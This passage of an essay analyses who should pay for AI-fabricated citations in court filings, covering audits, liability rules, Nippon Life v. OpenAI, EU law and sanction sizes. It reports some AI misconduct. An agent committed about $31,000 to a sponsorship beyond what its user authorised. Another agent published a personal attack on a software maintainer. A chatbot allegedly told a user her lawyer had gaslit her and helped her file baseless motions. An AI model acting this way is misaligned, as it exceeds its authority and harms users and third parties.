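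Critics often fault these rules because fake citations keep appearing. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that the patchwork of orders has done little to stop them. Another article there calls their persistence a structural failure and proposes that every electronic filing link to the sources it cites. The proposal has merit because a link is harder to fake than a promise that the citation is real. Neither article shows that courts with a rule receive as many fabrications per filing as courts without one.

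No published study seems to make this comparison, or to compare courts with and without fixed penalties, such as the set amount Oregon's appeals court charges for each fake citation. No one seems to have repeated the large 1991 survey of lawyers on how Rule 11 had changed their work, either. Law360 reports that litigators were double-checking AI output in light of judges' standing orders, which is the effect the orders were meant to have. But it doesn't indicate how many did so, or whether they would have checked anyway.

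Florida offers a way to test whether certification reduces fabrications. Its two largest judicial circuits, one of which covers Miami, began requiring certification before the statewide rule, according to Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings*. The statewide rule was meant mainly to replace such local orders, according to the National Law Review. If certification works, fabrications per filing should have fallen further after the statewide rule in circuits that had no order of their own. The comparison is imperfect, since the largest circuits may have acted early because they had more fabrications, and the statewide rule also gave judges new authority to impose sanctions.

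### An audit of ordinary filings

A better test would be to count fabricated citations in a random sample of filings, including those nobody had complained about. Several courts would agree to adopt a rule, such as a verification requirement or a fixed penalty, and a lottery would decide which adopted it a year before the others. Researchers would check randomly chosen briefs and motions from both groups of courts, filed before and after the rule took effect. They could collect the earlier samples at any time because old filings stay in court records.

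Suppose 2% of filings contained a fabrication at the start, both in courts with the rule and in courts without it. A year later, the share is 1% in the courts with the rule and 1.6% in the others. Better models and national publicity affected both groups and presumably account for the 0.4-point drop in the courts without the rule. Subtracting that from the 1-point drop in the courts with the rule leaves 0.6 points as the rule's estimated effect.

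Researchers would need about 14,000 filings in each of the four samples to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size by the usual statistical standard. They would need more if the same lawyers appear repeatedly, and about ten times as many if fabrications are a tenth as common.

Nobody knows how common AI-fabricated citations are. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that this leaves out fabrications nobody caught, and that the rate must be much higher among filings written with AI. A small pilot audit would give a better estimate and show how large the full study needs to be.

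Software could do most of the checking, but people would have to confirm the results. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested, built on GPT-5, found 84.4% of the citation errors in their test set, but its F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was only 55%. These figures imply that roughly six in ten of its flags were wrong, in a set where about a quarter of the citations contained an error. Errors are much rarer in real filings, so an even larger share of flags would be false alarms. Newer models may do better. The audit could also focus on whether cited cases exist, which a database search can usually settle. Lawyers could then read a smaller sample to find real cases that the filer misdescribed. They should not know each filing's court or date.

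Lawyers also miscite and misuse cases without AI. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, describes a system that found more than ten mistakes in appeal briefs from before ChatGPT, such as a citation to volume 216 of a series of law reports when the case was in volume 276. A former federal judge quoted in Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* said that some lawyers had long failed to read their cases thoroughly. The audit should therefore include filings from before late 2022 to measure how often people made such mistakes without AI.

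Even a good audit would probably underestimate the effect of a rule. A lawyer who works in several courts may start checking every brief because one court requires it, which would reduce errors in the comparison courts too. The researchers would also have to withhold the results from judges until the study ended, because lawyers who expected an audit to expose their errors would be more careful than the rule alone would make them.

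An audit would also help to estimate the probability that a filing with fabrications leads to a payment order. If the audit indicated that 1,000 filings in a district contained fabrications, and judges had ordered payment over 20 of them, the probability would be 2%. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts that courts report every AI-related sanction to the federal courts' administrative office. Those reports would provide a complete count of the payments, but estimating the total number of faulty filings would still require an audit.

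## Choosing who pays: the user, the employer or the developer

An order to pay can prevent errors only if it reaches someone who could have prevented them. In *Mata*, several people and companies could have done so. Steven Schwartz got the cases from ChatGPT. He was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without checking the citations. Their firm employed both men and paid for a research service that covered few federal cases. OpenAI built the chatbot that generated the fake decisions. Castel made the two lawyers and the firm jointly responsible for the $5,000 fine. OpenAI was not a party to the case.

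### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the accident, so a court doesn't have to work out which precautions were worthwhile.

The test is easy to apply when only one party could have prevented the error. If a lawyer mistypes a correct citation, the developer could not have prevented the mistake. The test is harder to apply to fabrications, because the deployer can check the output and the developer can make the model less likely to fabricate.

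In the earlier example, a law firm can check each AI-drafted brief for $150, which cuts the share with a fabrication from 5% to 0.5%. Suppose the developer could also add an automatic search of a case database, which would cost $20 per brief and halve the number of fabrications. Each faulty brief still costs other people $10,000, and the figures are again illustrative.

| Who takes care | Cost of care per brief | Briefs with a fabrication | Expected loss to others | Total |
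|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 5% | $500 | $500 |
| Developer only | $20 | 2.5% | $250 | $270 |
| Law firm only | $150 | 0.5% | $50 | $200 |
| Both | $170 | 0.25% | $25 | $195 |

If only one of them can act, the law firm is the cheapest cost avoider, but the lowest total cost requires care from both. These results also depend on the technology. If the developer's search removed 80% of fabrications instead of half, the developer alone could bring the total down to $120, and the firm's $150 check would no longer be worth doing because it would prevent only $90 of expected loss. A legislature that had good reason to make the firm pay might therefore have to reconsider after a software update.

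### Why splitting the bill weakens both sides' care

Sharing the loss seems natural when both sides can help, but it has a well-known flaw. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, explain it with a model of a manufacturer and a user. An accident causes a loss *L*, of which the manufacturer bears a share *s* and the user bears the rest. A little more care by the user lowers the chance of an accident by some amount *a*, and a little more care by the manufacturer lowers it by *b*. Each side adds care until the last bit costs as much as it saves that side:

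user: *(1 − s) × a × L* = cost of the extra care

manufacturer: *s × b × L* = cost of the extra care

The user and the manufacturer would each have to take the whole loss, *L*, into account to take efficient care. But their shares of *L* add up to one, so if the user bears all of it, the manufacturer bears none, and if they split it, both take too little care.

In this model the user is also the victim. When an AI error harms a third party, the deployer bears a share only if a court imposes it, but the arithmetic is the same. If every faulty brief in the example led to full payment, and the firm and the developer did not bargain with each other, the results would be:

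| Who pays the $10,000 | What they do | Total cost per brief |
|---|---|---|
| The law firm | The firm checks | $200 |
| The developer | The developer adds the search | $270 |
| Half each | Only one of them takes care | $200 or $270 |
| The firm if it did not check, otherwise the developer | Both take care | $195 |

If the firm and the developer split losses equally, checking a brief that the developer has already screened prevents $225 of expected loss but saves the firm only $112.50, so the firm skips the $150 check. If the firm does check, the developer's $20 search saves the developer only $12.50, so the developer has a reason to rely on the firm's check instead.

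The rule in the last row avoids this. The firm checks to avoid the bill, and the developer, expecting the firm to check, pays for any errors that still get through. This amounts to negligence for the firm and strict liability for the developer. A court must find out whether the firm checked and decide how thorough a check to require.

In this example, though, keeping the firm careful matters much more than perfecting the split. The best rule saves only $5 per brief compared with charging the firm alone, while charging the developer alone costs an extra $70 because the firm stops checking.

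### What pilots did when aircraft makers stopped paying

Helland and Tabarrok tested whether users become more careful when a manufacturer no longer pays for accidents. In 1994, the General Aviation Revitalization Act ended manufacturers' liability for accidents in small planes more than 18 years old. This change applied immediately to about 65% of the planes in the American registry. The manufacturers had designed these planes decades earlier and could do little to change them, so any change in safety had to come from the pilots and owners.

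Helland and Tabarrok estimated from a sample of 20,000 aircraft that the end of liability lowered a plane's yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. They got almost the same figure from planes that turned 18 after the law passed. They found no decline when they repeated the analysis as if the law had taken effect in 1987, which makes it less likely that old planes were getting safer for some other reason. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post by Tabarrok, gives 13.6% as the estimate in the published version of the study.

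After the law, pilots and owners retired more of the old planes and flew much less at night. To measure precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at crashes that investigators had blamed only on the weather, since the pilots in those crashes should be fairly typical. In these crashes, pilots of older planes were more likely after the law to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected in the past year. The evidence on which accidents became rarer is weaker. In the 2008 version, nearly all of the decline came from minor accidents, which would have had to almost disappear. Helland and Tabarrok considered that drop too large to believe.

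Pilots already had a strong reason to be careful, because their own lives were at risk. If the prospect of compensation still affected how they flew, lawyers who worry about their reputations may also respond to who pays for a bad citation. This is a good argument against rules that let a deployer pass the full cost to a developer.

The 1994 law limiting suits against aircraft makers is a poor argument for exempting AI developers without making deployers pay. When the aircraft makers stopped paying, the loss fell on pilots and owners, who could prevent it. If neither AI developers nor deployers pay, the loss stays with people like Avianca's lawyers, who have no control over how the other side drafts its briefs. Pilots' associations also lobbied for the 1994 law because they wanted manufacturers to resume making planes, so the people who lost the right to sue had agreed to the bargain. Third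 parties harmed by AI errors get little in return for giving up a claim.

The study also could not measure whether liability makes manufacturers design safer planes, because the planes it covered already existed. An AI developer can change its product after release, often without the user doing anything, so its response to liability could matter much more than a plane maker's response to suits over a 1960s Cessna.

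Heavy liability can also reduce safety by pushing people toward riskier products. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new planes by 90%. The fleet aged as a result, which they estimate raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The AI equivalent would be people moving to older or freely downloadable models with no company behind them.

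### The signer and the firm

The strongest reason to make whoever signs a filing pay for its errors is that the signer has the last chance to catch them before they waste anyone else's time. Checking that a cited case exists takes minutes and requires no knowledge of how a language model works. The signer also knows how the draft was made and which parts matter most. A court can identify the signer at once, without tracing a false citation to a particular model.

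But the signer may have had little control over the work. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a partner put the false citations in the motions, but the court also disqualified the two lawyers who signed them. Fining a junior lawyer also does not change the deadline that may have left that lawyer no time to check the work.

The law firm sets the deadlines, buys the software and decides whether anyone reviews a draft. It can also spot careless lawyers long before a judge can, and train or dismiss them. This is the usual economic case for *employer liability*, under which an employer pays for harm its employees cause in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself.

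In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the strict version of Rule 11 allowed sanctions only against the individual signer, not the firm. The 1993 revision reversed this, so a firm now normally shares responsibility for violations by its partners, associates and employees. The revision also softened the rule, which makes it hard to isolate any effect of holding firms responsible.

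Judges sometimes excuse a careful firm. In *Johnson*, the court relied on its general authority to police lawyers rather than on Rule 11. It declined to sanction the three lawyers' firm because the firm had made reasonable efforts to prevent this kind of misuse. That rewards firms for adopting good policies, but if a policy fails, the opponent may have to collect from an individual lawyer.

Employer liability weakens a lawyer's incentive to be careful if the firm pays and the lawyer faces no consequences. Making both responsible limits this problem, because they must then settle who bears the cost, and the firm knows much more than the court about what went wrong.

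For most known fabrications, however, making the firm pay too changes little. Most of the lawyers involved work alone or in small firms, where the signer and the firm are often the same person or nearly so. Most of the American cases in Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers, who have no firm. If having to pay doesn't deter these filers, the developer is the only other party that could be charged.

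### The developer

A developer can spread the cost of a precaution over many users. If a citation-checking feature cost $5 million a year and people drafted a million filings with it, it would cost $5 per filing, far less than any lawyer's time. No single user could justify building it. Deployers also have no control over changes in the model. Liu and colleagues found that invented citations rose between two versions of ChatGPT's free model. A litigant who checked as carefully as before would have faced about five times as many fakes after the change.

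Developers can also learn from sanctions when many users cannot. A lawyer who is sanctioned may file hundreds more briefs and can check them more carefully, but many self-represented people sue only once and have no later case in which to apply the lesson. A developer that had to pay in thousands of cases would notice the pattern and could add a warning, a database search or a block on citing cases the system cannot find.

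The developer is not always the only one who sees the errors, since anyone can read the sanctions orders that result from them. The developer has the conversations, but it doesn't automatically know which answers ended up in court, and it can't read the final brief before someone files it. Many people who receive an invented case look it up and discard it, so the same output can cost others $10,000 or nothing, depending on what the user does with it.

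If the developer had to pay regardless of whether users checked the output, careful users would subsidize careless ones. A general-purpose developer would spread the cost across all its subscribers, including people who never ask about law, and a lawyer who checked nothing would pay the same price as one who checked everything. The argument for charging the developer is therefore strongest for tools sold specifically for legal research, where the developer can foresee that the output will reach a court, and for users who cannot reasonably check the output themselves.

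The strength of the developer's position also depends on whether a person reviews the output before it affects anyone. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Nobody had to approve the sponsorship the way a lawyer has to sign a brief. The man could have forbidden the agent to spend money, but the developer could have made it ask before committing any user to a large payment. That would probably have been cheaper than relying on every user to think of a precaution.

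### An insurer's claim against OpenAI

The American insurer Nippon Life is trying to make OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pay for court filings that a user prepared with the chatbot. The user, Graciela Dela Torre, settled a disability claim with Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up any right to sue over it again. A year later, she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she could not. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the insurer's allegation that she gave ChatGPT the lawyer's correspondence and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and that the chatbot said he had. She then fired her lawyers and produced more than 60 filings across two lawsuits with ChatGPT's help.

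In a complaint dated 4 March 2026, Nippon Life (2026) asks for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. The $300,000 is about what the company says it spent responding to the filings, and comes to less than $5,000 per filing. In the terms used here, Dela Torre is the deployer, OpenAI is the developer and Nippon Life is the third party.

Most of this loss came from the number of filings, not from errors in them. The allegations include a fabricated citation, but Nippon Life's main complaint is that Dela Torre kept filing baseless motions, which she could not have produced "at the same volume and frequency" without ChatGPT. A perfect citation checker would have saved the insurer very little. To prevent the loss, OpenAI would have had to make ChatGPT tell Dela Torre plainly that her settlement was final, or stop drafting for her. Either might have cost OpenAI little in her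 case, but a chatbot that refuses to question settlements would also be no help to people tricked into signing one.

Nippon Life's legal theories have little to do with who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, helping Dela Torre abuse the courts and practicing law without a license. The contract claim requires that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to breach it. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the necessary knowledge or intent. Nippon Life answers that the intent was OpenAI's own, as shown by how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about the chats through its monitoring systems. Kalish finds it inconsistent that OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice while portraying it as a mere text predictor.

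OpenAI could therefore win because it intended no harm, even if it could have prevented the loss at little cost. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief may also intend no harm, but Rule 11 still requires a reasonable inquiry. The problem with the claim about practicing law is that Nippon Life relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 statute that bans companies from providing legal services in Illinois.

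Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the failure was in the design, not a hallucination, and that the dispute is about product liability. A product liability claim would avoid the argument over intent and focus on what OpenAI could have built differently, which is much closer to Calabresi's test. But American product liability law generally covers injuries and damaged property, not purely financial losses such as legal fees, so Nippon Life might have struggled to recover that way too.

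In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the complaint should be directed at users who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The case was still pending on 9 October. If the judge allows it to proceed, OpenAI may have to disclose what it knew about Dela Torre's conversations, which would be useful evidence of how much a developer can see.

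### Charging both and letting them recover from each other

A court can avoid choosing between the deployer and the developer by making them *jointly and severally liable*, which means that the victim can collect the full loss from either. Whoever pays can then recover a share from the other. Victims need to find only one party with money, and they don't have to prove how the two should divide the loss. The deployer and developer, who have the prompts, drafts and server logs, can argue between themselves about what caused it.

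Letting each side recover from the other doesn't by itself solve the problem of incentives. How much care each side takes depends on how much of the loss it expects to bear after that recovery. If courts routinely divide the loss in half, both will take too little care, so the division has to depend on what each side did.

Yao proposes using the record of the interaction between the user and the AI system to decide who pays. When the user controls each step, the system is an ordinary tool, and the developer pays only if the system was defective or lacked a proper warning. When the user and the system plan together, courts could borrow from the rules for contractors and professional advisers. When the system departs from what the user authorized, as the Davos agent arguably did, responsibility shifts toward the developer. Yao places *Mata* in the second group because the chatbot supplied the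 legal authorities and the lawyers acted on them.

The proposal is sensible for agents that take many steps, but it depends on complete logs, which the developer usually controls. For fake citations it may not be worth the expense, because studying a long chat transcript to divide a $5,000 loss could easily cost more than the loss itself. It would be simpler to make the signer and the firm pay the opponent promptly, and let them seek reimbursement from the developer only when a tool sold for legal work failed in a way that a reasonable check would not have caught.

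Contracts can undo any of these choices through a *disclaimer*, which denies or limits responsibility, or an *indemnity*, which is a promise to repay someone for a loss. Suppose a statute makes the developer pay the $10,000 for a faulty brief, but the developer's terms of service require the law firm to repay that sum. The firm then bears the loss. If the statute instead charges the firm, a firm with enough bargaining power could insist that the developer indemnify it.

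Such terms can improve on the legal rule when both sides understand them. In the example, a firm that bears the whole loss and checks its briefs would save another $25 per brief by using a tool with the database search. The developer can add the search for $20, so both would gain if it charged $22 more. They would then reach the best total of $195 even though the law makes only the firm pay for the loss. This would be harder if the law made the developer pay, because the developer can't easily see whether the firm checked its briefs. The developer could still try, for instance by promising to cover only errors in briefs that the firm had checked with a tool that keeps a record.

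This bargaining fails when users can't compare error rates or don't read the terms. Someone using a free chatbot has no price to negotiate. Developers can also write terms that users ignore, at no cost to themselves. The complaint in *Nippon Life* alleges that OpenAI changed its usage policies on 29 October 2025 to prohibit tailored legal advice, months after Dela Torre started filing. Such a ban makes it easier to blame the user for misuse, but it prevents errors only if the chatbot's behavior changes too.

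Such a term does not bind the third party, who never agreed to it. A legislature that wants the developer to keep bearing part of the loss can make indemnities for that part unenforceable. This prevents a powerful developer from shifting the loss back to its users, but it also blocks some bargains that would have placed the loss on whoever could avoid it at the lowest cost.

### What European law covers

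The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) places liability on the developer first. It updates the rules on defective products and expressly includes software. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May, the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December.

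Several articles deal directly with how to divide the bill:

| Situation | Rule in the directive |
|---|---|
| A defective component, such as a model inside another company's product, causes harm | The makers of the product and the component are both liable |
| Two or more companies are liable for the same damage | The victim can collect everything from any of them, and the one that pays can seek recovery from the others under national law |
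| Someone else's conduct also contributed to the damage | The company still owes the victim the full amount |
| The victim was also at fault | A court may reduce the payment |
| A contract limits the company's liability | The limit has no effect against the victim |

A deployer's carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victim. A deployer that merely uses a product is not liable under the directive, but one that substantially modifies the product and puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A company also counts as the manufacturer if it puts its name on a product and presents itself as the maker. This could include many businesses that offer a customer-service chatbot under their own brand.

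The directive lets companies shift some of the cost among themselves. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek recovery from that company. Such a waiver protects small suppliers from claims that could ruin them, but it removes part of their reason to prevent defects.

None of this would have helped Avianca or Nippon Life. The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It covers financial losses that result from such damage, but not the cost of answering a false citation. It also might not cover many wrong answers from chatbots. A passage in the directive's introduction, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, classifies software, but not information, as a product. If a chatbot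 gives wrong instructions for repairing a gas heater and a neighbor is hurt, courts would have to decide whether the harm came from information, as the developer could argue, or from defective software, as the neighbor could argue.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, covered fault-based claims. It would have eased victims' burden of proof, let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence, and presumed under some conditions that a provider's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Someone in Europe who suffers only a financial loss from another person's AI error now has to rely on national law, including the loser-pays rules of most European courts.

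### American statutes, bills and defamation suits

California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves simply by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Neither developers nor deployers can therefore leave the victim with the loss on that ground. But as Yao points out, the statute doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between them, so a developer and a user can each still argue that the other caused the harm.

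Members of Congress have made two proposals that go further, neither of which is law. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a bill that would remove some of the obstacles to third-party lawsuits against AI developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers pay when their models do something unintended that harms a third party, according to the news outlet Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Such a rule fits an agent that acts without anyone's approval, like the one that bought the Davos sponsorship. It fits a fabricated citation less well, because a person chose to file what the model wrote.

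Defamation suits raise the same problem of divided responsibility, since a false statement harms its subject only when other people read and believe it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist using ChatGPT had received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon found that the story was false and never published it. Walters also could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages.

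The result is consistent with Calabresi's test, because the reader could easily check the claim and did. The disclaimer also helped defeat the claim of a third party who had never seen or agreed to it, because its warnings were part of the reason a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. That reasoning is harder to apply when readers do believe the answer. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has sued Google, alleging that it lost customers because of a false AI summary in search results. Those customers had no duty to Wolf River to check what they read, and no court could sensibly hold them liable for failing to. Google built the system and showed them its answers, so it is the only party available to pay.

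An AI agent can also publish a false or damaging statement before any person has read it. Yao describes a case from early 2026 in which an autonomous agent wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code contribution. Its operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to post and did not review the article. The operator could have insisted on approving each post, which would have taken little effort and no technical skill. The operator is therefore a better candidate to pay than the developer, at least where the software offered a way to require approval.

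## Choosing what triggers payment and how much is owed

After deciding who pays, lawmakers must decide what triggers a payment and how large it should be. If the trigger catches few errors, payments must be larger to have the same effect on filers.

### Four triggers

A filer could owe money for losing the case, for filing carelessly, for any error at all, or only for harm that someone proves.

| Trigger | What the court has to decide | Owed by a careful side whose brief still contains a fake | Owed by a careless side that wins |
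|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the case | Who won | The winner's costs, if it loses | Nothing |
| A careless filing | How much checking was enough, and whether the filer did it | Nothing | The set amount |
| Any error at all | Whether the error is there | The set amount | The set amount |
| Proven harm | What the error cost someone | Whatever the victim can prove | Whatever the victim can prove |

Losing the case is a poor trigger for fake citations because a party who files them and wins owes nothing. It is better suited to weak lawsuits, though it also charges people who lose close cases. *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory* (Bebchuk and Chang, 1996) studies rules under which payment also depends on how strong the case looked to the court at the end. Such a rule could spare a plaintiff who narrowly lost and still charge one who lost badly.

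Suppose again that a plaintiff spends $1,000 on an AI-drafted suit for $100,000 and that the defendant's costs are $50,000. A plaintiff with a 5% chance of winning has an 80% chance of losing badly, and one with a 40% chance of winning has a 5% chance of losing badly. If only bad losers pay the defendant's costs, and winners bear their own, the first suit is worth −$36,000 and the second $36,500. If every loser pays the winner's costs, they are worth −$43,450 and $9,400. The narrower trigger still makes the weak suit a bad bet, but it reduces the value of the stronger one much less.

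This depends on judges telling the two apart. *Sanctioning Frivolous Suits* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1993) treats penalties for frivolous suits, including those imposed by mistake, as a cost that plaintiffs weigh before filing. If judges called every loss by the second plaintiff a bad one, that plaintiff's suit would be worth only $9,000.

Proven harm is more useful for setting the amount owed than for triggering payment, because some people can't document their losses. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a New York case, *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, in which a judge in April 2026 refused fees to one defendant who had not shown how many hours its lawyers spent on the other side's fabricated cases. In Oregon, people without lawyers cannot recover attorney fees, even for time they spend looking for cases that do not exist. The court's own hours don't appear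 on anyone's bill either.

None of the four triggers requires proof that the filer used AI. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court in *Whiting* never expressly found that AI had produced the fake citations. The court objected to citations that no lawyer had read and verified, whatever their source.

### How careless is careless enough?

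Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry, but in part of the United States a careless lawyer can still escape a sanction. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, explains that federal appeals courts apply different standards when judges raise cases on their own initiative, which is how most AI cases begin. Most ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done. Three require conduct close to contempt of court, and the one that covers New York requires bad faith.

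David Schwartz, who represented Donald Trump's former attorney Michael Cohen, avoided sanctions because of the bad-faith requirement. Cohen supplied three cases that did not exist, and Schwartz cited them in a motion because he believed a respected colleague had found them. The judge thought this showed "extreme carelessness" at most.

A rule that sanctions only bad faith gives an honest but hurried lawyer no reason to check citations. The lawyer owes nothing for an honest mistake, so spending $150 on checking doesn't reduce expected sanctions, however large the fine for bad faith. The rule mainly affects what lawyers do after someone challenges a citation. Rodriguez proposes removing the bad-faith requirement and giving judges more freedom to compensate opponents. Removing the requirement would probably do more to prevent errors.

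A negligence standard works almost like strict liability when a lawyer cites a nonexistent case, because the citation comes close to proving carelessness. A quick search would have exposed the fake, so a judge can infer that nobody looked. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a lawyer argued that he had relied in good faith on a well-known research company's AI tool. The court said this was "no excuse" and fined him.

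The two rules differ more when a filer misdescribes a real case. The Oregon Judicial Department tells AI users to verify that every case exists and that every quotation appears in the cited case, but a paraphrase only has to be "objectively reasonable". This division is sensible because whether a quotation appears in a decision is a matter of fact, while two competent lawyers can summarize the decision differently.

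Judges who apply a negligence standard must also decide how much checking is enough, and they may require more than the loss to others justifies. Oregon's Court of Appeals has said that a lawyer who lets AI write a brief and then only checks the citations is not practicing law competently. Reading ten cited cases for half an hour each would cost $2,400 at the $480 hourly rate in *Fang*, while an unchecked brief in the worked example costs other people an average of $500. The reading would therefore cost more than it saves if its only purpose were to protect the opponent, but lawyers owe it to their clients anyway, which is a good reason to require it.

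### Making up for errors nobody finds

Suppose a faulty brief costs others an amount *L*, and only a share *q* of faulty briefs leads to an order to pay. A filer who owes *D* under each order expects to pay *qD* per faulty brief. The filer bears the full loss when *qD = L*, so

*D = L / q*.

Polinsky and Shavell derive this formula for punitive damages. If the loss is $10,000 and *q* is 10%, the payment is $100,000, of which $10,000 covers the loss in this case and $90,000 makes up for the nine faulty briefs that led to no payment.

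A smaller payment can be enough to make the firm check. The $150 check lowers the chance of a fabrication from 5% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, it pays for itself if

0.045 × 0.10 × *D* ≥ $150,

which requires a payment of about $33,333. Under negligence, a firm that has checked owes nothing even if a fake gets through, so the check removes its entire risk of payment. The condition becomes

0.05 × 0.10 × *D* ≥ $150,

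and $30,000 is enough.

| Rule | Payment per faulty brief | What the check saves the firm | Does the firm check? | Expected loss per brief that the firm doesn't bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10,000 | $45 | No | $450 |
| Strict liability | $33,333 | $150 | Just | $33 |
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $450 | Yes | $0 |
| Negligence | $30,000 | $150 | Just | $50 |
| Negligence | $100,000 | $500 | Yes | $50 |

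Raising the payment under negligence never removes the last $50 of expected loss from each checked brief, so the rule does not limit how often people use AI. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) established the general result. A firm that used AI to go from 100 checked briefs a year to 1,000 would raise the expected loss to others from $5,000 to $50,000 and owe none of it.

The expected loss that remains after a proper check could matter most for documents worth little to the sender. Someone who expects to gain $20 from each AI-written bug report will keep sending them under negligence, even if each one leaves $50 of expected loss after a proper check. Strict liability would stop this. But under strict liability for errors, senders would still owe nothing for the time people spend reading documents that have no errors.

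Court sanctions look small beside these payments. In the federal Rule 11 cases that Rodriguez collected, fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500. Under strict liability, a $7,500 fine would justify the check only if at least 44% of faulty briefs drew one. The largest fee award, $85,567.75, would justify the check if about 4% of faulty briefs led to an award of that size. But lawyers can't assume they would face one that large, since it came from four related cases with repeated misuse of AI.

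Lawyers who are caught also lose clients and reputation, so a smaller payment is enough to make checking worthwhile. Under strict liability, a firm that expected to lose $20,000 in business whenever an order became public would need to owe only about $13,333 in addition to that loss for the check to be worthwhile.

### Limits on large multiples

Under strict liability, a careful firm would face a one-in-2,000 chance of owing $100,000 for each brief it filed. If it filed 200 briefs a year, it could expect to owe that amount about once a decade. The average cost is only $50 per brief, but a single $100,000 bill might put a lawyer who works alone out of business. Under a negligence rule, careful firms avoid this risk as long as judges recognize their care.

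Raising the payment all the way to $100,000 also achieves little in this example. A payment slightly above $33,333 is enough to get the firm to do the first check. The optional second check costs $40 and removes the remaining errors, but its net benefit is only $10 per brief, and it requires a payment of at least $80,000 when *q* is 10%. A designer who worries about ruinous bills could reasonably set the payment well below $100,000.

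American law also limits large multiples. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be much more than nine times compensation. A payment of $90,000 on top of a $10,000 loss is exactly nine to one, but if *q* were 5%, the formula would require nineteen to one. That decision concerned a jury's award, not a fine for a faulty brief. Rule 11 separately limits a sanction to what deterrence requires. When federal judges shift fees under their general authority over a case, *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017) ordinarily limits them to the fees that the misconduct caused, which rules out a multiple.

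Judges' reluctance may be a tighter limit than either of these. Under the strict version of Rule 11, judges who disliked mandatory sanctions could decline to find a violation. If tripling the payment made judges order it a third as often, lawyers would expect to pay the same as before.

A multiple should not apply to people who report their own errors. If a lawyer who discovers a fake citation after filing and stays silent has a 10% chance of owing $100,000, silence costs $10,000 on average. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that charging people who confess slightly less than the average cost of silence encourages them to confess without weakening deterrence. Confession also helps the victim, who usually wastes fewer hours when warned early.

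Courts already reward candor, though they have no set formula for how much. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a post on a state bar's blog, describes a firm that promptly admitted two fake citations in Oregon and satisfied the court with its corrective steps. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended a lawyer from practicing before it for six months and said the penalty was severe because the lawyer had repeatedly failed to be candid.

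### Oregon's price list

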